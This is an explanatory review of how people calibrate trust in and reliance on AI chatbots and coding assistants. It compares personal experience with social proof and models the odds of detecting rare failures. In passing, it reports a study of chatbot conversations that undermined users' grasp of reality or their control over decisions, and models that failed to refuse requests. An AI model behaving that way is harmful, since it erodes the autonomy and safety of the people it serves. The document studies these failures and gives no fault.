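# Social proof versus personal experience in how people come to rely on AI tools

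## Trust, reliance and the sources they come from

People who use AI tools, such as chatbots and coding assistants, mostly cannot inspect how the tools work. They judge a tool mainly by using it and seeing how it performs, or by adopting the confidence of other people, such as colleagues who use it, reviewers who rate it and the many customers it already has. Research on both predates chatbots and comes from studies of industrial automation, choices that carry rare risks, the spread of new technologies and online ratings. More recently, experimenters have begun to run similar studies with chatbots.

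Suppose a woman with a sore back asks a chatbot which painkiller to take, and it suggests ibuprofen. She has had good answers from it for months, and everyone in her office uses it too. Ibuprofen is fine for most adults but can harm people with kidney disease, and the chatbot did not ask whether she has it. Her own experience and her colleagues' use of the chatbot are both reasons to follow its advice, but the advice could still be bad for her. Similarly, a coding assistant whose code has always worked for a programmer can produce new code that looks right but is wrong.

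*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 38% of those with jobs used them for tasks at work. At about the same time, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults for its Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust. In the past year, 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice. Of those who had used it for physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

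That gap has two possible explanations, and a single poll cannot distinguish between them. Good experiences may have raised the users' trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been the ones to try it. The non-users had never used AI for this purpose, so their view must have come from other people, the news, or their own experience with AI on other tasks.

Programmers' trust is more conditional. In the Developer Survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 14,304 people said how far they trust AI output at work. Of these, 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it, 12% did not trust it for most work tasks, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow combines the answers to report that 87% have some level of trust, compared with 31% the year before, but the two surveys offered different answer choices. The 87%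 also includes programmers who trust output when they can check it, and they are relying mostly on the check. Even so, 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the respondents behind all these figures chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, so they may not resemble developers in general.

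### Trust and reliance come apart

Trust is a person's belief that a tool will do what they need, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, and researchers measure it by what people do. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen trusts it if she thinks its advice is sound, and relies on it if she takes the ibuprofen on that advice.

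Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people work with automated systems, explained why trust and reliance should be distinguished. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it isn't worth the effort. A researcher who uses reliance to measure trust will therefore also pick up the effects of workload, self-confidence and anything else that influences what people do.

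In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for an hour or a little more each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a human and one from an AI. Some explanations contained errors the researchers had inserted. The explanations were unlabeled in the first round, but in later rounds they had labels naming the source, sometimes falsely. Throughout, the students thought aloud and talked about where they go for help.

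The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI a great deal despite distrusting it, because they could use it at any hour without being judged. One student who called AI "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Eight interviews are too few to establish this, particularly as the students described their own reliance and nobody observed it. The interviews do show that a person can knowingly separate trust from reliance. The much larger KFF poll points the same way. KFF reports that 31% of those who used AI for physical health did not trust it to provide reliable health information. When KFF asked everyone who had used AI for health about their major reasons, 65% named quick advice and 36% the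 comfort of looking things up privately. Only 18% named a belief that the information was as reliable as a health care provider's. Use is a loose measure of reliance, since a person can read an answer and then ignore it.

Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or relies on a tool and how well the tool performs. It fails when people trust or rely on the tool too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance on AI as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

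A user can have an accurate sense of how often an AI tool is right without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, a user who expects about that accuracy and accepts every answer will still accept all five wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis raise this problem with studies that only count how often people agree with an AI, because blind compliance with an accurate system produces good results. They found 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately. The problem is worst for tools that rarely fail, because their high average accuracy makes it more reasonable to trust them and gives users less reason to look closely at any one answer.

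Published studies don't always separate trust from reliance. Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), uses "trust" to mean reliance itself. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user follows an AI's predictions. Irlenbusch insists that researchers can't infer calibration from use or acceptance alone and need separate evidence of how well the system performs.

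### Own experience and other people's

Personal experience is what a person learns from the outcomes of their own use of a tool. Someone may use a tool for months and gain very little of it, because users often never find out which answers were right. Outcome feedback means learning, after acting, whether the output was correct. A programmer often gets it within seconds by running the code, although some bugs take much longer to appear. The woman with the sore back may never get it, since her back would probably have improved anyway. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest had no professional opinion to compare with the AI's advice.

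Social information is anything a person learns about a tool from other people. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, groups people's reasons by source, including their own use, the experiences of friends, family and colleagues, online discussions, and reports from media or experts. For finding out about failures, the content of social information matters more than its source. A colleague can pass on a choice, a rating or a report of a specific failure, and each contains quite different information.

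A choice is the fact that someone uses a tool or has stopped using it. In an office full of chatbot users, these choices show that each person had some reason to use the chatbot, but not what the reason was. One colleague may have tested it for weeks, while another uses it because the employer pays for it. The student who thinks AI is terrible at math but still uses it looks like a satisfied user to someone at the next desk.

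A rating is another person's overall verdict, such as stars in an app store, a survey score or a remark over lunch that the tool is really good. It shows whether the person was pleased, which a choice alone does not, but it leaves out what they asked, what came back and whether they ever checked. Satisfaction also doesn't show that the raters believe the answers. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses, yet 31% of the same group did not trust AI for reliable health information. At least a fifth of these users must therefore have been satisfied with answers from a tool they did not trust.

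A failure report is another person's account of one specific thing that went wrong, such as "It told my father to take ibuprofen, and he has bad kidneys." The report contains a request, an answer and a reason the answer was bad, and a listener can test it by asking the chatbot the same question. But the listener does not learn how many similar requests went well, and may not learn whether the fault lay with the tool or with the way the father phrased his question.

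Social proof means treating other people's use or approval of a tool as evidence that it is good. Choices and ratings can both serve as social proof, and they usually become more persuasive as more people join in. A failure report persuades through its content, so one report from one person can be enough. Forty colleagues who are happy with the chatbot do not make the story about the father's kidneys any less true. A bad rating, or a colleague who gives up the tool, is negative social proof, which warns people but leaves out the same particulars as a good rating.

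There is little evidence on whether social proof or personal experience influences users more. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) cites earlier work in which word of mouth from peers strongly affected people's intention to use a technology, sometimes more than broader social norms did. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that ChatGPT's reputation correlated with trust less strongly than other perceived qualities did, and suggested that personal experience may matter more. That inference is weak, because the other qualities included expertise and ease of use, which students can also hear about from friends. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns the decision to start using a tool and the other concerns trust in a tool that students may already know well. This fits Lee and See's account, in which a person's initial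 trust may rest partly on gossip and other indirect experience, and then changes with the history of the relationship.

### What it takes to detect a failure

An intermittent failure can affect any user, at a low rate per use. For example, a coding assistant may occasionally call a library function that does not exist, and the risk is about the same whoever is asking. A selective failure affects only some users or some kinds of request. The ibuprofen advice is an example, because people with healthy kidneys can ask the same question for years, get the same answer and never have cause to complain.

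How much weight other people's good experiences with a tool deserve depends on how the tool fails. If a coding assistant fails intermittently, a colleague's clean record is evidence about the risk the next user faces, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much stronger the evidence becomes with more clean records. If a chatbot gives advice that fails people with kidney disease, the clean records of healthy colleagues are almost no evidence about the risk to someone with the disease. Lee and See came close to this point when they observed that the effect of indirect experience depends partly on whether a person can relate other people's situations to their own.

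Their review also uses two terms close to the distinction. Trust has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what a system can do, and high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions rather than the system as a whole. A user with functionally specific trust might let a chatbot draft her letters but ask a pharmacist about her tablets. Neither term quite covers a tool that serves one user well and the next one badly on the same request.

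A person can detect an AI tool's failure only if they receive the faulty output or hear about it, and then notice the failure. The failure affects their reliance only if they also remember it the next time they decide whether to rely on the tool, and let it change their decision.

The noticing rate is the share of failures that the affected person recognises as failures. Wrong advice in confident, fluent prose looks much like right advice, and people may overrate their ability to tell the difference. KFF found in a later poll that most people who use AI or social media for health information feel able to tell true from false, and suggested that this may be why few check what they read. People can also miss a failure in plain view, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did when they had a failing system in front of them for a whole day without noticing.

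Users may also forget a single bad answer after months of good ones. Even if they remember that the tool can be wrong, they may not change how they use it. Another of the students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed knew that AI "hallucinates", meaning that it makes things up, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Users who do change how they rely on a tool need not give it up. After hearing about the father's kidneys, a sensible user might keep asking about painkillers but mention her medical history each time.

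For people to hear about a failure that happened to someone else, that person must both notice it and report it. The reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that the affected person tells others about. If users notice half of all failures and mention one in ten of those, they report five out of every hundred. But a report requires only that someone noticed the failure and mentioned it, and that person may still use the tool every night. A failure shows up in someone's choices only if they noticed it, remembered it and then visibly used the tool less. It shows up in a rating only if it was bad enough to lower their overall verdict.

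## The chance that one user, or many, will see a failure

Suppose that in one use out of every 1,000, a coding assistant calls a library function that does not exist, and that this risk is the same for every user and request. If p is the failure rate, the chance that one use goes well is 1 − p. If the result of each use is independent of the others, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

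If the assistant fails 0.1% of the time, a programmer who uses it 500 times has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, chance of seeing at least one failure. About 61% of such programmers will see none, even though the tool is no more reliable for them than for anyone else.

Some real problems with chatbots are about this rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, looked for three ways a chatbot might undermine a user's grasp of reality or control over their own decisions. Severe cases of each occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations.

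### What a clean record rules out

The same formula gives the highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible after n uses without a failure. By convention, this is the rate at which n uses would all succeed only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never had a disaster with a procedure, and said it was valid for n above 30.

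After 500 uses without a failure, the programmer can rule out failure rates above about 0.6%, which is six times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 uses without a failure.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a medical example. An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the new agent were as risky as the old, it would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

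The rule applies only to failures that users of AI tools would notice. If the programmer notices one failure in ten, the chance of noticing at least one in 500 uses falls from 39% to 5%, and 3,000 uses without a noticed failure would rule out only true failure rates above about 1%.

### Pooling many users

If 1,000 programmers each use the assistant 500 times, about 500 of their 500,000 uses fail. If they notice 10% of these failures, they recognise about 50. If they tell others about 5% of the failures they notice, they report 2.5 on average, and the chance of at least one report is 92%. In general, that chance is 1 − (1 − pqr)ᴺⁿ, where p is the failure rate per use, q the noticing rate, r the reporting rate, N the number of users and n the number of uses per user.

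The result depends heavily on q and r, as the table shows for the same 500 failures.

| Noticing rate | Reporting rate | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.25 | 71% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05 | 5% |

These rates are only illustrative, and real reporting rates vary a good deal. The formula also shows that a programmer is more likely to hear of a failure from others than to notice one first-hand when the number of other users multiplied by the reporting rate exceeds one. The noticing rate doesn't change this comparison because it affects the programmer and the other users equally, whereas the reporting rate reduces only what the programmer hears from others. At a reporting rate of 5%, there must be more than 20 other users, assuming that they use the tool as often as the programmer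 does and that their reports reach the programmer.

How often users notice a failure depends on what kind of failure it is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by its number of queries to estimate the number of incidents, using several definitions of failure. In its tests, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Gemma, another model, produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Gibberish is easy to notice, but a user may well be pleased with an answer that the model should have withheld.

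Drug safety researchers also depend on people to report rare harm, so they have long used such models. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992) calculated the chance of receiving at least one report of a new side effect, and the chance of then concluding that it was not a coincidence. Both were generally low.

If people report only some of the harm, the number of reports divided by the number of uses gives a lower limit on the true risk. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, tested this on Pandemrix, a flu vaccine that caused narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in some children and teenagers. By mid-August 2010, the Finnish authorities had received one report from 688,566 vaccinated young people. A later study counted 46 cases, or about one in 15,000. The lower limit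 was correct, but as an estimate it would have been too low by a factor of 46. Regulators advise against using it as an estimate, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to current practice in drug safety.

### False reports

This all assumes that every report is true. Suppose that one programmer in 100 also complains of a failure that was not the assistant's fault, perhaps because they had installed the wrong version of the library. The 1,000 programmers then produce 10 false reports and 2.5 true ones, so only a fifth of the reports are true. Real collections of reports can be about this unreliable. Anderson and Borlak (2011), in *Correlation versus Causation?*, re-examined 226 reports of liver and bile problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine, and judged that the drug was a probable or likely cause in only about 20%.

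With this many false reports, the 92% chance of at least one true report is of little use, because even a faultless assistant would get about 10 complaints. Even 13 complaints would be weak evidence of a fault, since a faultless assistant would get that many or more 21% of the time.

A few complaints are stronger evidence of a fault when false reports of that kind are rare. If a faultless assistant would attract an average of only 0.1 complaints about deleted files, three or more would arrive by chance about once in 6,500 times. Bégaud and colleagues (1994), in *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting*, did this calculation for medicines, using the background risk of the illness, the number of patients treated and the share of cases reported. They concluded that more than three reports are a strong warning for very rare conditions, such as a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The same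 threshold means much less for common conditions. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* makes this point about problem gambling, which has a background rate of about 1.1%, compared with 0.0006% for the blood condition. By the same reasoning, three complaints that a chatbot's answers were unhelpful are almost no evidence of a fault.

The rarer a failure is, the fewer false reports it takes to outnumber the true ones. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) analyses a screening test for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. With one false alarm in 13,000 tests, only 4.9% of positive results are real.

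A reported failure is easier to check if it happens often. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, advises programmers hunting a rare bug to design a test that triggers it more often. A bug that appears in 10% of runs has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 44 runs. A specific failure report can help in the same way, by identifying a request on which the tool often fails. But if every request has a one in 1,000 chance of failing at random, repeating the reported request ten times has only a 1% chance of reproducing the failure.

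### When only some users are at risk

Now suppose that a chatbot harms 2% of its users, in 20% of their uses, and never harms anyone else. After 20 uses, one of these users has a 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99% chance of having experienced the failure. The other 98% of users will never experience it, however long they use the chatbot.

If a tool fails 20% of the time for 2% of users and never for the rest, the average failure rate is 0.4%. If every user faced that average rate instead, each would have about an 8% chance of seeing a failure within 20 uses. In either case, 1,000 users with 20 uses each would see about 80 failures in total. About 77 people would see at least one if the risk were even, compared with about 20 people seeing around four each if it were concentrated.

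Personal experience is very good at detecting this kind of failure, provided that the people affected recognise it. A user who starts with a 2% chance of being in the vulnerable group, and then has 20 uses without a failure, can lower that chance to about one in 4,000. But if people notice only a tenth of the failures, a vulnerable user has only a 33% chance of noticing any in 20 uses, so a user who notices none should lower the 2% only to 1.3%. The ibuprofen example has this problem, because a person whose kidneys are at risk may feel no different for a long time.

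Other people's experience is much less help. Ten acquaintances chosen at random have an 18% chance of including someone from the vulnerable group (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and it would take about 150 to raise that chance to 95%. At the noticing and reporting rates used above for the programmers, a user has about a 0.4% chance of hearing about the failure from ten acquaintances.

However, acquaintances are rarely a random sample, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. This makes vulnerable users more likely to hear about the failure and everyone else less likely. Suppose everyone has ten friends, and half the friends of vulnerable users are also vulnerable. Since friendships run both ways, only about 1% of everyone else's friends can then be vulnerable. Almost every vulnerable user has at least one vulnerable friend, while for everyone else the chance of having one falls from 18% to about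 10%.

Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017), in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, found the matching pattern in people's beliefs. They surveyed about 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea about traits such as smoking, asking how common each trait was among the people they knew and how common they thought it was in the whole country. When people mostly knew others like themselves, those in a minority overestimated its size and those in the majority underestimated it. If vulnerable users made up 2% of all users, and everyone knew only people like themselves and judged from friends, vulnerable users would put their share at 100% and everyone else would put it at zero.

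Other people's experience with a tool is a good guide for a user only if they resemble the user in ways that affect whether the tool fails. For someone with kidney disease who asks a chatbot about painkillers, the experience of a friend with the same disease is informative, but that of a friend of the same age and in the same job may not be. Similar friends may also all ask the chatbot the same few questions. If so, ten friends who have seen no failures provide little more evidence than one.

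A selective failure barely changes a chatbot's average rating. Suppose everyone would normally give the chatbot 4.6 stars, but the vulnerable 2% give it one star instead. The average falls by 2% of 3.6, or about 0.07, to 4.53. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, an average of 200 ratings is uncertain by about 0.07 anyway. If the vulnerable users are instead pleased with the harmful answers and give five stars, the average rises slightly, to 4.61.

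### A rational learner

The standard model of how a rational person would learn from such evidence is Beta updating, which counts good and bad outcomes. It represents the learner's prior beliefs as imaginary outcomes, *a* of them bad and *b* good. After *x* real bad outcomes and *y* real good ones, the learner should expect a failure rate of (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *x* + *y*). The model represents the learner's full belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible failure rates that narrows as the counts grow.

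Suppose the programmer starts out expecting one failure in 1,000 uses, with a = 1 and b = 999. After 500 clean uses, the expected failure rate is 1/1,500. If one of the 500 had failed, the rate would be 2/1,500, and another 1,500 clean uses would be needed to return it to 1/1,500. So when failures are rare, it is rational to let one failure outweigh many successes. People depart from this benchmark, often by giving too little weight to the chance of a rare failure.

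The starting counts matter most when the learner has seen no failures. Many analysts start with a = 1 and b = 1, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Winkler and colleagues object that this implies a 50% chance that a new contrast agent harms more than half of all patients, which nobody believes. They start instead from the known risk of the old agent. After 167 patients without harm, their best estimate for the new agent is 0.022%, with an upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They conclude that it is better to use everything one knows than to choose a deliberately cautious number. But most users of a new AI tool have no starting information as reliable as the old agent's record.

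Beta updating also covers what people learn from each other. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed it for online marketplaces, adding together the counts from different buyers. A colleague's 500 uses without a failure then count as much as the programmer's own, though a listener can give less weight to sources they trust less. Adding up the counts is a mistake for selective failures. Suppose a vulnerable user with four failures in 20 uses pools records with 49 colleagues who each had none in 20. The pooled failure rate is 0.4%, although this user's rate is 20%.

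Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, tested whether a similar model describes real people. Fifteen pairs of participants looked for threats in images with two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated their trust in it, and heard their partner's rating of the other. For the better drone, a model that included the partner's ratings predicted people's trust with a typical error of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model based on personal experience alone had a typical error of 0.085. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger model had two more adjustable parameters for each person and was tested on the same data used to fit it.

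In Guo and colleagues' model, two partners who both rate a drone at 0.9 learn nothing from each other. If they exchanged counts instead, as in Jøsang and Ismail's model, their agreement would make both more certain. A rating doesn't show how many uses it is based on, and that number matters most when failures are rare.

### Independent failures, honest reports and a stable tool

The calculations so far assume that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which this assumption is false. If every attempt succeeds when a hidden cause is present, which is 10% of the time, and fails otherwise, the chance of two successes in a row is 10%. If the attempts were independent, it would be 1%.

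Something similar happened to users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports that complaints about worse answers at first looked like normal variation, but came from three separate bugs that produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people using its coding tool had at least one message misrouted this way, and once this had happened to a user, their later requests were likely to go to the wrong server too. The failures therefore clustered on some users for a reason unrelated to who they were or what they asked.

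Observers can also share a blind spot or bias. *Too good to be true* (2016) analyses police line-ups in which every witness picks the same man. If there is a 1% chance that something about the line-up makes them all pick him, confidence in his guilt begins to fall after three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. Similarly, if none of a programmer's colleagues could recognise a certain failure, a hundred of them reporting no problems is no better evidence that the tool is free of it than one.

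The calculations also assume that people report honestly, as Guo and colleagues assumed of their cooperating pairs. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings partly by praising each other.

Finally, the tool has to stay the same, and AI tools often don't. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that companies change a model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing the name or address customers use to access it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 such services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of them. Official tests go out of date too. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a company tested and documented may not be the one it now serves.

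Users also cannot count on the company to catch every harmful change first. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding tool to keep final responses to 100 words or less, after weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. InfoQ (2026) lists this instruction among the changes Anthropic later examined when it reviewed the tool's problems.

An update that might have changed the tool's behaviour makes earlier evidence out of date. If the programmer has had 500 uses without a failure but the assistant changed after the first 400, discarding those 400 raises the upper limit given by the rule of three from a 0.6% failure rate to 3%. Users who don't know whether or when a tool has changed can give older evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail do this with a forgetting factor, a number below one that multiplies the weight of every past outcome each time a new one arrives.

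Forgetting makes rare failures harder to rule out. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the whole record never counts for more than 100 uses, so no clean record, however long, can rule out failure rates below about 3%. Even a factor of 0.999 leaves rates of up to 0.3% plausible, three times the rate in the programmer's case. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a forgetting factor for AI agents that negotiate with each other, and an agent's trust in that model stays below 11/12 however well its counterpart behaves.

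Many users can together replace outdated evidence faster than one user can. A programmer who uses the assistant five times a day, and notices every failure, needs 600 days to collect 3,000 uses without a failure, and most tools will have changed by then. A thousand such programmers make 5,000 uses a day. But if they notice one failure in ten and report one in 20 of those, the chance of at least one true report takes about 120 days to reach 95%.

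## What people learn from using a tool themselves

How well a tool has worked so far affects how many of its failures a user notices. A programmer who has just started using a coding assistant may read every line it writes. After a few hundred good answers, she will probably skim and may miss a call to a library function that doesn't exist. Psychologists first studied this change in people who supervise machines, because computers were taking over tasks that pilots used to do by hand.

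### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the instruments for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults each completed four half-hour sessions with an automated system that fixed some malfunctions and missed others. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. In one group, the system fixed 14 of every 16 for some people and nine for others, and this rate stayed the same until near the end. In the other group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone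 that the system was not completely reliable and that they should deal with whatever it missed.

After about 40 minutes, people whose system kept changing were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it did not handle. People with a steady system caught far fewer, and the gap widened over the sessions. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the automation off, so people had to respond to every malfunction themselves. The steady group then improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

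Parasuraman and colleagues called the steady group's behaviour complacency, which means failing to check a system because one assumes, without good reason, that it is working. They suspected that people form a view of steady automation early and then stop revising it, but are less likely to settle on a view of automation that keeps changing.

Complacency builds in steps. A tool works well for a while and the user has other things to do, so she checks its output less often and misses more of its failures. The tool then seems more reliable to her than it is, which gives her a reason to check even less. In the flight simulation, if someone missed a malfunction, the program quietly corrected the instrument after ten seconds, so anyone who checked the instruments only occasionally would have seen mostly normal readings.

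Checking a tool's output less often can greatly distort a user's impression of it, because she notices fewer of its failures. Suppose one coding assistant fails in 10% of uses, and the user checks everything it writes and catches every failure. In 100 uses she will notice about ten. Another assistant fails in 1% of uses, so she checks only a tenth of its output and will notice 0.1 failures per 100 uses on average. She therefore notices a hundredth as many failures from the second assistant, although it actually fails a tenth as often as the first.

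However, people caught malfunctions very efficiently when watching the instruments was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied, so reliability alone did not make them complacent. The level of reliability also seemed to matter less than its steadiness. In the 1992 experiment, people whose steady system missed two of 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from people whose steady system missed seven, although these subgroups were small because the experiment had only 24 participants.

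In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) approximated a rare failure by making the automation fail only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks to do or if it came late in the session. Competing tasks are a serious problem for AI tools because people often use a tool so that they can attend to something else.

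More recent experiments have used systems that make few errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system that made only two errors at each level of time pressure. They answered first, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure and by about 45% under medium and high pressure, because many people gave up a correct first answer. The difference between the time pressure levels was not statistically significant.

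People also check less when a tool agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Each person made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and chose again, without learning the right answer. They spent about half as long on the second choice when the suggestion matched their first. For some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one of the explanations, and 87% missed it. In all of those cases the AI had agreed with the person's first choice. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, so the 87% is probably not a fair measure of inattention. The difference in time is better evidence, and it suggests that people are worst at catching a tool's mistake when they have made the same mistake themselves.

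Checking less can be sensible. If a check takes one minute and an unnoticed failure wastes 20 minutes, checking saves time only when more than 5% of answers are wrong. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases. But someone who has stopped checking can no longer tell whether the failure rate is still below 5%.

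A gradual decline in a tool's accuracy is hard to spot, even for someone who sees every error. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which an aid's accuracy could fall by 5% or 10% without warning to the 60 people using it. If an aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, the average number of errors in 20 uses rises from two to three. An aid that had stayed at 90% would still make three or more errors in 20 uses about a third of the time, so three errors are weak evidence of a decline.

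### When people see a tool fail

People who do notice a failure sometimes overreact to it. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. The term "algorithm aversion" now means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, and judging it more harshly than a person who makes similar errors.

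In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. At first they thought the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it.

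Complacency and algorithm aversion can coexist because they usually have different causes. Complacent users have not noticed the tool's failures, while averse users remember at least one. The same programmer could be complacent about bugs that take months to surface and stop using an assistant over a crash she saw at once, even if the hidden bugs did far more damage.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people judge an automated aid's reliability when they have more or less exposure to it and when its errors are more or less noticeable. It also separates calibration (how closely estimates match actual reliability) from sensitivity (whether people give higher estimates to more reliable tools). Someone who estimates that a 99% accurate tool is 80% accurate and a 90% accurate tool is 70% accurate is sensitive but badly calibrated.

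*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much money people bid to use an AI tool. 577 American adults first saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. This gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

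Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell as errors increased, as expected, but by six cents rather than 20. Participants had to write their own prompts in the second part, and doubts about their own skill could explain why most bids were so low. Those doubts would also shrink the differences between groups, though probably not by this much.

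These people were far from abandoning the tool, even after watching it fail half the time. However, the experiment does not directly test algorithm aversion, because everyone saw at least one error. It shows how people respond to further errors, and a first error might do much more damage to their trust in a tool that had seemed perfect.

Anthis and colleagues showed people failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Earlier work had found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy, which makes sense if they assume that whatever is easy for a person is easy for a machine. That assumption is often wrong for AI tools. Here, people who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and people who saw errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference small enough to be chance. But errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful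 they expected AI to be in a questionnaire. Errors on easy tasks may affect trust more than reliance, although the difference in the questionnaire was also small.

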